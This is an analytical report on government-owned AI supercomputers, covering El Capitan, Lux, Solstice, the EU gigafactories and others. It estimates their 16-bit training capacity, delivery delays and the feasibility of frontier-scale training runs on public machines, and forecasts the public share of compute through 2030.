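Suppliers usually advertise an AI machine by its speed in the shortest number format its chips support. NVIDIA gives a combined 2,200 exaflop/s for Solstice and Equinox, two machines planned for Argonne, without stating the precision. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned that this was almost certainly a 4-bit or 8-bit figure. The chip count suggests 4 bits. The two machines would have 110,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, so the figure works out to 2×10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which is Blackwell's 4-bit peak with the doubling for sparse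 calculations. Its 16-bit peak without that doubling is an eighth of that, about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, so the pair would have 2.75×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists 20 exaflop/s at 8 bits for its new machine, Lux, which is about 10 at 16 bits after the same adjustment. The tables below use 16-bit peaks without sparsity, and the 90-day training capacity assumes 40% utilisation as before.

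| Running machine | Owner | AI chips | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 90-day training capacity (FLOP) | Who paid | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US government | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 4.4×10^19 | 1.4×10^26 | US government | March 2025 |
| Aurora | US government | about 64,000 Intel | about 3×10^19 | about 9×10^25 | US government | January 2025 |
| JUPITER Booster | EU and German public bodies | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 2.3×10^19 | 7×10^25 | EU and Germany | November 2025 |
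| LineShine | Chinese public body | 45,360 LX2 processors | at most 2.3×10^19 | at most 7×10^25 | Chinese public funds | June 2026 |
| Frontier | US government | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 1.4×10^19 | 4×10^25 | US government | April 2023 |
| Alps | Swiss public body | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 1.1×10^19 | 3.3×10^25 | Switzerland | September 2024 |
| Lux | US government with AMD (mixed) | 4,000 AMD MI355X | 1.0×10^19 | 3.1×10^25 | US government and AMD | November 2026 |
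| KISTI-6 | South Korean public body | 8,496 Nvidia GH200 | 8.4×10^18 | 2.6×10^25 | South Korea | 2026 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japanese public body | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6.1×10^18 | 1.9×10^25 | Japan | January 2025 |
| Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public body | 108,000 Sunway | 6.0×10^18 | 1.9×10^25 | Chinese public funds | 2021 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5.4×10^18 | 1.7×10^25 | British government | July 2025 |

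The figures in the Aurora and LineShine rows are estimates based on each machine's score on the TOP500's lower-precision test. KISTI-6, the machine named after the Han River, was the fastest newcomer on the November 2026 list.

In the next table, "contracted" means a government has chosen a supplier for a machine it is buying. "Announced" means a government and its partners have promised a particular machine but have not made clear what each has committed. The remaining plans are proposals or targets.

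| Planned machine | Chips | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 90-day training capacity (FLOP) | Who would pay | Promised date | Status and date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna (US) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unpublished | unknown | unknown | US government | late 2026 | contracted, May 2025 |
| Mission and Vision (US) | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unpublished | unknown | unknown | US government | 2027 and 2028 | contracted, July 2026 |
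| Discovery (US) | AMD MI430X, number unpublished | unknown | unknown | US government | 2028 | contracted, October 2025 |
| Alice Recoque (France) | AMD MI430X, number unpublished | unknown | unknown | EU and member states | from 2026 | contracted, November 2025 |
| Equinox (US, mixed) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5×10^19 | 7.8×10^25 | US government and partners | 2026 | announced; still in planning, June 2026 |
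| Solstice (US, mixed or private) | 100,000 Nvidia | 2.5×10^20 | 7.8×10^26 | mostly private investors | none | proposed, July 2026 |
| EU gigafactories (mixed) | about 100,000 each | 2.5×10^20 each | 7.8×10^26 each | mostly companies | none | proposed, 2025 |
| British expansion | not chosen | 1.05×10^20 in total | 3.3×10^26 if one machine | British government | 2030 | target, July 2025 |
| FugakuNEXT (Japan) | Fujitsu and Nvidia, number unpublished | about 1.5×10^20 | about 4.7×10^26 | Japan | about 2030 | in design, August 2025 |

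The Solstice and gigafactory rows assume Blackwell chips. Newer chips would raise both figures.

### The Genesis Mission and its money

Most of the new American machines now belong to the Genesis Mission. President Trump created this programme by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

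The best-known figure for the Genesis Mission's budget is more than $5 billion in federal commitments, which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced in July 2026. Burt (2026) reported the figure, along with the first 278 projects to win funding, in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The programme covers data, models, automated laboratories and research grants as well as supercomputers, and Kratsios did not say what share of the total goes on machines.

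The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes a $293 million call for research proposals. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. The grants pay for scientists to use AI on problems such as fusion and materials design, and don't add any public machines.

Even if all $5 billion went to hardware, it would be less than the $6 billion Argonne wants for the first phase of a single centre. It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

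Companies have so far contributed little by the standards of AI spending. Burt reports that Microsoft promised $60 million over three years, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud services. The mission's consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies, but membership doesn't commit them to pay for a machine.

### Lux took about a year

Lux is the mission's first new machine and the first test of the partnership model that the Department of Energy has adopted to avoid its usual multi-year purchases. A supplier helps pay for a machine and gets part of its computing time in return. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) predicted that the model would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". The department announced Lux on 27 October 2025 and planned it for early 2026.

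Lux arrived about eight months late. In June 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory still described it in the future tense. StorageReview later reported that the machine was under construction and that funded projects would probably start using it in October. Lux entered the TOP500 on 16 November with a Linpack speed of 0.22 exaflop/s. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

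Lux took a little under 13 months from announcement to service. JUPITER took about twice as long from contract to full speed, so the new approach seems faster. But Lux has about a sixth as many AI chips as JUPITER, and it went into a computing centre that already had staff, storage and cooling. Lux's 90-day training capacity is less than a quarter of El Capitan's.

The government also gives up some of the machine's time under the arrangement. Lux has about 500 nodes, each a computer with eight AI chips, and offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission. AMD uses some of the other half for its own development work and sells some to partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months.

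The Genesis half is equivalent to 200 nodes, or 1,600 chips, running all year. At 40% utilisation those chips would perform

1,600 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 5×10^25 FLOP

in a year. El Capitan could do that much work in about five weeks. AMD's share of the cost is not public, so it is impossible to say whether the government got a good price.

### Machines the government is buying outright

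The same announcement covered Discovery, Frontier's successor at Oak Ridge, which went through the traditional competition and should arrive in 2028. The department promises performance "far exceeding Frontier". That is a modest goal for AI by then, since Frontier has a third of El Capitan's 16-bit speed.

The number of chips in Discovery isn't public, but its budget allows a rough estimate. The department says public and private investment in Lux and Discovery totals more than $1 billion. El Capitan cost about $13,500 per AI chip, and Argonne's request implies at least $60,000 per chip if the first phase covers the whole centre. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 17,000 and 74,000 chips. Current AI chips are much more expensive than El Capitan's were, so the lower half of that range is more likely. Discovery could still exceed El Capitan's AI speed with fewer chips, because each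 will be two generations newer.

HPE will build two machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). A first server, containing only the platform's general-purpose processors, was due at Los Alamos for testing in the summer of 2026.

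Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, will also use Vera Rubin chips. The Department of Energy announced it in May 2025 and expected it in late 2026. The department's March 2026 slides show a smaller early-access system, Cech, for preparing software before the main machine opens. They also list ALCF-4, an eventual successor to Aurora.

Livermore is further from a purchase. Its operating company, LLNS, has issued a request for information asking suppliers what technology could be available in 2029 or 2030 for a future computing centre. The request commits neither side to anything. El Capitan took almost seven years from a much later stage.

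These machines are likely to be built, since the government has chosen suppliers for all of them except ALCF-4 and Livermore's future centre. How much they will add to public AI computing is much less certain, because their buyers also want to run simulations and the announcements focus on scientific uses.

### Is Solstice the centre Argonne is trying to finance?

Solstice would be much larger than any of these. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, it would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Nvidia and Oracle would deliver it with the laboratory and the Department of Energy. The October 2025 announcement did not give a price, a completion date or how the cost would be split. Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips in its existing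 data centres, which amounts to cloud access rather than public ownership.

Nine months later, Argonne was seeking private funding for a centre of the same size. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the laboratory had asked companies and universities how to build and use a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation with about 100,000 AI chips. Nvidia had signed on as an "anchor partner" to supply chips, but Argonne still needed one or more private partners to assemble the system or provide the infrastructure. It estimated that the first phase would require at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months.

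The two projects are almost certainly the same. They share a site, a chip supplier, a programme and an unusual size. Argonne called the proposed centre the largest AI computing resource in the world for science, engineering and medicine, which would make little sense if it were building an equally large machine next to it. Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* also still described Solstice as "in the planning stages" in June 2026, a month before the request.

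The link is still an inference, because neither Smith nor Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) mentions Solstice in reporting the request. Oracle's role is also unclear. The Department of Energy's slides from March 2026 still listed Solstice as a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, but Smith names only Nvidia. Oracle may have withdrawn, or Argonne may be looking for investors to join Oracle.

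The planned chip may have changed too. *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, gentic.news' machine-written summary of an Nvidia blog post, lists Solstice with 100,000 Vera Rubin chips and 5,000 exaflop/s. Per chip, that would be two and a half times Blackwell's advertised speed, again almost certainly at 4-bit precision. Switching to newer chips would make sense for a delayed project, but a machine-written summary is weak evidence of a switch.

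Responses to Argonne's request were due on 21 August 2026. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 university and research computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable level of access for academic researchers and students, and to let groups of smaller institutions reserve capacity together. It also wanted private financing to widen "who can do AI-enabled science", not only increase what the largest players can do.

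CASC had reason to raise this, because the proposed business model depends on selling access. Washington Technology reports that Argonne wanted to hear from organisations that might use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve computing capacity. Investors who put in $6 billion will want a return, and every hour they sell is one that public researchers can't use. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* links to Argonne's answers to questions about the request, but Argonne doesn't appear to have announced an investor, a contract or a construction date since.

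Solstice therefore belongs with the proposals. Equinox, its 10,000-chip companion, is closer to being built because it would go into an existing computing building at Argonne, but it is late. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that Equinox would come in the first half of 2026, and Argonne had said that construction would begin immediately. In June, the laboratory still listed it as in planning. Amir's November report described Lux as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was presumably not running by then.

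### Europe and Britain

JUPITER remains Europe's largest public AI machine. The next one of similar standing will be Alice Recoque. EuroHPC JU and its French-led partners ordered it from AMD and the French company Eviden in November 2025 for about €554 million, including several years of operation. It will use the same MI430X chips as Discovery and should exceed one exaflop/s on Linpack. Its AI speed can't be calculated until the buyers publish the number of chips.

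The EU's AI Factories are more numerous and much smaller. Each combines a public supercomputer, which may be new, upgraded or already running, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC JU had chosen 19 by October 2025. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a US think tank's index of 185 government-backed AI projects, lists one of them, 1HealthAI in Spain, with a total budget of $97.1 million and no published number or type of chip. Spending that whole budget on hardware at Argonne's $60,000 a chip would buy only about 1,600 chips. The 19 AI Factories are therefore best seen as a way to spread access across Europe.

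The EU's proposed AI gigafactories would be far larger. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed helping to finance four sites, later raised to as many as five, with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It planned a €20 billion fund, with companies supplying most of the capital. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, but these were only offers to take part in a future competition, and the respondents had not committed any money.

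A gigafactory and Solstice would thus be about the same size. In both cases a public body has set a target for the number of chips but is relying on companies to fund most of the project. Five gigafactories with Blackwell chips would have seven times the combined 16-bit speed of the ten public machines now running. None of that capacity should count until investors sign contracts, and even then much of it would serve commercial customers.

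Britain's plan relies more on public money. Isambard-AI is the largest machine in its AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that researchers can apply to use. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for the resource to grow twentyfold by 2030, and the government's compute roadmap that July set the target at 420 "AI exaflops".

The British programme's 420 exaflop/s also needs converting to 16-bit speed. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips reach its advertised 21 exaflop/s only at 8 bits with sparsity. Dividing 420 by four gives 105 exaflop/s, or 1.05×10^20 FLOP/s, at 16 bits. The whole programme would then have about as much computing power as 106,000 H100s, or 2.4 El Capitans. That total implies 3.3×10^26 FLOP of training capacity over 90 days, but it would be spread over several sites, so no single machine would have that much.

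### Asia, Canada and the Gulf

Japan has the clearest long-term plan in Asia. FugakuNEXT will replace Fugaku, the country's leading scientific supercomputer, in about 2030. Fujitsu is designing the CPUs, and Nvidia is supplying the accelerators. The published goal is at least 600 exaflop/s at 8-bit precision. If that figure assumes sparsity, as such figures usually do, the 16-bit peak would be about 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s, or three and a half times El Capitan's. A design target four years ahead is less reliable than an order, but Japan's government has consistently replaced its flagship machines.

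In October 2025, South Korea's government was planning to deploy up to 50,000 new Nvidia chips through a national computing centre and cloud companies. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, all 50,000 would have a combined peak of 1.25×10^20 FLOP/s, nearly 15 times that of KISTI-6. They would be split among more than one machine, and the cloud companies would own some of them.

A government can also sponsor a model without supplying the computer. In an example CNAS describes, South Korea's science ministry helped fund the language model A.X K1, which the telecoms company SK Telecom trained on 1,024 to 1,536 of its own Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took roughly 2×10^24 FLOP, which El Capitan could supply in little more than a day.

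India takes the rental approach further. By late 2025 its national AI programme had arranged for researchers and start-ups to use about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, mostly in private companies' data centres. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defines public compute as any programme that uses government funds to give people access to computing, which would include India's. But the programme adds almost nothing to the total of publicly owned computing. Davies and Vipra see a risk that such subsidies simply go to established companies.

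Public information is least complete for China. Davies and Vipra describe a network of data centres owned by city governments, but there is no reliable public count of the AI chips in them. LineShine and the older Sunway machine are probably a small part of the computing capacity that Chinese public bodies own.

Canada has no machine to list in the table, but its December 2024 strategy set aside up to C$705 million for a new public AI supercomputer. At Argonne's price per chip, that money would buy fewer than 10,000 chips.

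Spending is a poor measure of computing power. CNAS finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment in its index. One of the Emirates' operational projects, an Oracle cloud for Abu Dhabi's government, has a budget of $3.54 billion and somewhat more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. That comes to more than $800,000 a chip, so most of the budget must be for other things, such as software and services. Together, the chips have about the same 16-bit speed as Lux.

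CNAS warns that its investment totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the original documents often don't distinguish them. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, but the number of announcements is a poor guide to how many chips will be running in any given year.

### How much depends on counting mixed ownership

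Whether partnerships count as public barely affects today's total, since adding Lux to the ten public machines raises their combined speed by about 6%. It matters far more for planned machines, at least in the United States, where the only ones with published chip counts are partnerships.

| American machines counted | Combined 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier | 8.8×10^19 | 1.0 |
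| With Lux | 9.8×10^19 | 1.1 |
| With Lux and Equinox | 1.2×10^20 | 1.4 |
| With Lux, Equinox and Solstice | 3.7×10^20 | 4.2 |

The table leaves out Doudna, Discovery, Mission and Vision, whose sizes are unknown, so it understates how much computing capacity the government will own outright. It also doesn't account for retirements, and Frontier will probably shut down around the time Discovery starts running.

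Solstice might not qualify even as a mixed machine. A privately owned project counts as mixed only if government provides more than a quarter of its funding, and Argonne wants to avoid using taxpayers' money for most of its centre. Solstice could be a private machine on a public site if private investors owned the computers and the government contributed only land, electricity connections and some of the running costs. Excluding Solstice, partnerships increase the American total by 40% instead of quadrupling it.

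Ownership would matter less if the government had a firm contract for a large share of the computing time. Half of Solstice, for example, would be almost three times as fast as El Capitan. The contract's terms would also determine whether the government could use the whole machine in an emergency or for one long project, and Argonne's request left those terms open.

### Announced dates and actual ones

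Past announcements give some guide to how far the dates in these plans can be trusted.

| Machine | First promised for | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | January 2023 for users | open in April 2023 | 3 months |
| Lux | early 2026 | running in November 2026 | about 8 months |
| JUPITER | 2024 | full speed in November 2025 | about a year |
| Isambard-AI | summer 2024 | full service in July 2025 | about a year |
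| El Capitan | delivery by late 2022 | delivery finished in May 2024 | about a year and a half |
| Equinox | first half of 2026 | apparently not running in late November 2026 | at least 5 months |

All six machines missed their promised dates, and the median delay for the five completed ones is about a year. Frontier's delay looks shorter than it was because its promised date was set in 2022, when most of the work was already done. The sample is small, but it covers both traditional purchases and the new partnerships, and both Lux and Equinox used or planned to use chips already on the market. A realistic date for Discovery or Vision is probably 2029.

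A signed contract has been a good guide to a public machine's size, but not to its delivery date. Isambard-AI has the 5,448 chips that its backers announced in 2023, and El Capitan is nearly twice as fast as its contract required.

Nobody has finished a partnership on the scale of Solstice or the gigafactories, so there is no comparable record for them. Lux, the only completed example of the American model, has about 4,000 chips and needed AMD's support. Solstice needs 25 times as many chips, and its partners announced it before they had secured the money.

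## Could a public machine be given over to a frontier-scale training run?

A government could give a whole supercomputer to one training run, but no published example comes close. Of the language models known to have been trained on public machines, Apertus appears to have used the most compute. Swiss universities trained it in 2025 on Alps, the national supercomputer, using about 6.7×10^24 FLOP. That is about a fifteenth of 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Alps could theoretically deliver five times as much compute as Apertus used in 90 days at peak speed, but it was shared with other users and its chips ran well below that speed.

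### How laboratories share out the hours

The US Department of Energy awards 60% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris (a smaller machine at Argonne) through a programme called INCITE. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply. Over four months, panels of experts judge the science, and staff at the computing centres check that each team's software is ready. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and gave time to 75 projects. A second programme, ALCC, gave one-year awards to 56 projects in July 2025, according to ALCF, the centre that runs Argonne's machines.

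INCITE measures time in node-hours, each the use of one node for an hour. A node has four AI chips on Frontier and six on Aurora. Awards on either machine typically range from 500,000 to 1 million node-hours, Teknovation.biz reports. One of the largest for 2026 gives 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier to a study of a protein on the surface of HIV. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, according to Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, so the award comes to

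1,228,800 / (9,408 × 8,760) ≈ 1.5%

of the machine's year, or the whole of Frontier for about five and a half days.

A particle physics project received even more, with 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier, according to INCITE (2026). The Aurora portion is about 2% of the node-hours that machine has in a year. At 40% utilisation, it would provide about 8×10^24 FLOP of training, slightly more than Apertus needed. This estimate uses Aurora's node count and chip speed from *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there.

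In 2024 INCITE gave a University of Maryland researcher 600,000 Frontier node-hours to train new kinds of neural network, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. At 40% utilisation, that allocation provides about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 70 times as much, so it could not go through the ordinary competition, and the department would have to set aside its usual rules.

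### What 90 days would displace

Using all of Frontier for 90 days would take 20.3 million node-hours, which is 41% of INCITE's yearly share of the machine, or 20 to 40 typical awards. If the department left INCITE's share alone, the run would use 62% of the time left for everyone else. Either way, it would displace other research, because demand already exceeds supply. Researchers asked INCITE for more than 141 million node-hours for 2026, while the programme's share of Frontier and Aurora is at most about 105 million.

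The projects that would lose time include a simulation of 35 trillion particles to help interpret surveys of the universe, a study of how tungsten fails in fusion reactors, and work on a fusion pilot plant. Some are AI projects themselves, such as one that trains models for materials science. Universities could not take on much of this work. According to Shu and colleagues, most leading campus machines run at 10 petaflop/s or less, under a hundredth of Frontier's Linpack speed. On El Capitan, the run would displace weapons simulations, which the government may be even less willing to postpone.

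Much of this science could wait three months. But a government that wanted to keep up with companies would have to repeat the run every year or so, and science would permanently lose about a quarter of the machine's time.

Using a quarter of the machine for a year would be less disruptive, but the model would be finished nine months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 2.3 (3^0.75) in those nine months, so a company could then train an equally good model with less than half the compute.

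Computing centres sometimes clear a whole machine for one user, but for shorter periods than a frontier-scale training run would need. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on Apertus's successor, says that an unrelated project needed all of Alps for about two weeks in 2026, though the Apertus team kept training at night and at weekends. American policy currently favours spreading resources across many projects. The Genesis Mission supports 297 in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

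### What public machines have trained

An early example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration trained on France's Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022. The table compares it with later models. The compute figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token, except the figure for Apertus, which its developers published.

| Model | Machine | Chips | Tokens | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) |
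|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay | 384 Nvidia A100 | 366 billion | 3.5 months | 3.9×10^23 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Alps | 2,048 to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 | 15 trillion | about 3 months | 6.7×10^24 |
| Mula-7B-A1B, 2026 | Aurora | 1,536 Intel | 4 trillion | unpublished | 3.1×10^22 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, 2026 | Alps | 2,048 Nvidia GH200 | 2 trillion more | 31 days of running time | 8.4×10^23 more |

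For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × 7×10^10 × 1.5×10^13 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) confirms both inputs and estimates 6.74×10^24 FLOP. The 7% difference is probably because the rule leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones.

Apertus 1.5 appears to be the largest publicly documented training run on a public machine in 2026. The team continued training its existing model on text, images and audio instead of training a larger one, and used about an eighth of the compute used for the original model.

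The work on Aurora was mainly a test of the machine. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026), Intel researchers describe models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Mula-7B-A1B, which uses 1.3 billion of its 7 billion. They also built a model with 220 billion parameters, but trained it on only 100 billion tokens because they wanted to show that the software could handle a model that size.

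### How much of the peak speed training achieves

At full speed on 4,096 chips, the Apertus training run processed 723 tokens per second per chip, about 33% of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. The technical report gives 90 days as a realistic time because jobs stop, restart and save their progress, which lowers utilisation over the whole run to about 21%.

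Apertus fell short of Alps's theoretical capacity because it used at most 38% of the machine's chips and achieved about half the 40% utilisation that the capacity estimate assumes. If El Capitan also reached only 21% utilisation, it could deliver about 7×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, half its theoretical figure, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four months.

Other measurements vary widely:

| Training work | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
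|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B on Alps | 4,096 | 33% at full speed, 21% with overheads |
| Apertus 1.5 70B on Alps | 2,048 | 20–33% while running, about 17% with overheads |
| Brain-image model on JUPITER | 64 to 256 | about 8% |
| Lucie 7B on Jean Zay | 512 Nvidia H100s | about 5% |
| Reference language models on several supercomputers | hundreds of H100s | 32–40% |

The JUPITER figure is calculated from the chip-hours and operation count in *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026). It probably reflects the small vision model more than the machine, since the run used at most about 1% of JUPITER's chips. The Lucie figure is based on the 574,564 chip-hours in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which may cover more than the main run. The last row shows that public machines can reach the usual 40% on modest jobs. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) also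 reports that the older A100 chip reached 50–64% of its peak speed in the same tests.

Xu and colleagues note that a power limit keeps the Alps chips from ever reaching their nominal peak, so the machine's figures look slightly worse than they should.

Vooturi and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for Aurora. They report scaling efficiency instead, which is the share of per-chip speed that a job keeps as it grows. It stayed at about 90% up to 6,144 chips. This is encouraging, but scaling efficiency can be high even if each chip runs slowly to begin with. The test also covered less than a tenth of Aurora, and a frontier-scale run would need nearly all of it.

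### Why the runs lost time

Most of the trouble on Alps came from the systems around the chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes months of repairs.

Short control messages between the chips got stuck behind other traffic when the network was busy. Engineers from the supercomputing centre worked with suppliers to give those messages priority. They also combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones, because each exchange has a fixed delay. Even after this work, the run on 4,096 chips reached only about 80% of the speed per chip of a small run.

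Storage caused similar problems. Other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, so the same training program ran at different speeds on different days. The team moved its data to solid-state drives, which made the speed much steadier. Later, during reinforcement learning, every chip tried to load its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model at once. The engineers changed the program to read the model once and send it to the chips over the network.

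Some faults were in low-level software. A Linux bug, for example, kept crashing nodes. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest Linux version approved for Alps in 2025 still lacked it.

Rare faults also become common when thousands of chips work together. In the reinforcement learning software, two processes on a node sometimes picked the same network port, and the job failed. The chance was about 0.6% at small scale but 78% on 256 nodes. That is almost exactly what independent failures on each node would produce:

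1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 ≈ 0.79

Nearly every attempt to run on all 2,688 of Alps's GH200 nodes would have failed. A laboratory that has trained on only part of its machine should therefore expect new problems when it tries to use the rest.

Interruptions continued even with experience. The three main stages of Apertus 1.5 70B ran in 101 separate pieces over 734 hours, so the job stopped about every seven hours on average. Some stops were caused by failures, and others came at the end of a scheduled slot.

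Chips from other suppliers add more work. For Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues built their own training library and rewrote the code for the part of the model that chooses which parameters to use. Together with a better way of dividing memory between chips, this made training up to 1.7 times as fast. They also had to handle nodes that kept running but produced meaningless numbers, which could have spread through the model and ruined its saved copies. Their program now detects such a node, stops the run and restarts it with a spare.

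### Staff, data and experiments

Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 and about 90 other contributors. The most intense work on the first version took eight months, after preparations that began in 2024. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, and HPE, which supplied the machine, also lent engineers. Coles and colleagues conclude that such a project needs sustained expertise in everything from network hardware to training software. Few simulation projects need all of that expertise at once.

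The final run uses only part of the machine time, as it does at the companies. The supercomputing centre set aside 9 million chip-hours for the whole Apertus 1.5 project, but the logged production runs used only about 2 million. The rest covered smaller experiments, later training stages, evaluation, idle time and some related projects. At the same ratio, a frontier-scale run that took 90 days would require about ten more months of machine time, although smaller machines could provide some of it.

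Public institutions can find it harder than companies to obtain training data. The Apertus teams used only openly available data, left out material with restrictive licences, and removed pages whose owners had since opted out of automated collection. Collecting permitted data also caused problems. While the team was downloading images for Apertus 1.5, its program repeatedly contacted addresses on security blacklists. Internet providers then blocked an address shared by Alps users, which could have cut off unrelated science projects. The team paused the downloads until it had built a better filter.

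Methods matter at least as much. One example is Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. By the usual rule, its pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, half as much as Apertus's, because Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours. Apertus's main run took roughly 6 million chip-hours on much slower chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as competitive with larger open models such as GLM-5.2.

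A well-run public project can still trail far behind, as Apertus 1.5 shows. On a test of finding and combining information in 128,000-token texts, its 70-billion-parameter version scored 65.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model less than half its size, scored 94.9%. The comparison can't separate the effects of data, methods and compute, but it shows that training a large model on a good machine isn't enough to keep pace.

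### What money could fix quickly

Computing time is the easiest shortage to fix, because a government can rent it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies a price of about $2 per H100-hour. At that rate, Apertus's main run would cost about $12 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $180 million to $260 million at the utilisation Apertus achieved. Short-term rental may well cost more, and the government would need to find 40,000 to 60,000 chips free for the same 90 days. But even $260 million is less than half of what El Capitan cost, and renting would not interrupt the simulations running on public machines.

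Money could also quickly buy faster storage and spare nodes for a machine the government already owns. Better software for AMD or Intel chips would take longer, because engineers have to find many of the faults by running large jobs. Licences could make more training data available, but negotiating them takes time, and a public body may still decide not to use everything a company would.

Experienced staff are harder to get quickly. A government can offer higher salaries, but companies want the same people. Practice helps. Xu and colleagues report that two performance problems in the second Apertus project closely resembled earlier ones, so the engineers could solve them faster. A government that wants the option of a frontier-scale run should therefore train smaller models regularly before it clears a whole machine for a large one.

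## Will governments hold frontier-scale machines by 2030?

In 2030 governments will almost certainly still own machines that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, as El Capitan can today. They probably won't own one that could complete that year's largest company training run in 90 days, and they are very unlikely to own one even a tenth as fast as the largest private site. Each forecast depends on a few growth rates, some much less certain than others.

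### The public share of the leading machine's speed

In March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the peak speed of Colossus, then the leading company machine. Since 2019 the leading public machines had been getting 1.9 times faster each year and the leading company machines 2.7 times faster, as Pilz and colleagues found. If both rates last another five years, the public share in March 2030 will be

22% × (1.9 / 2.7)^5 ≈ 4%

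Epoch AI has a faster private rate. The capacity of the largest private site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate the share would be

22% × (1.9 / 3.3)^5 ≈ 1.4%

The first private rate covers individual company machines at 16 bits over six years, while the second covers whole sites at 8 bits over less than two. Comparing the site rate with a 16-bit rate for public machines also mixes 8-bit and 16-bit figures, but that isn't why the result is so low. Using Pilz and colleagues' 8-bit rates for both, 1.8-fold for public machines and 3.2-fold for company ones, still gives 1.2%.

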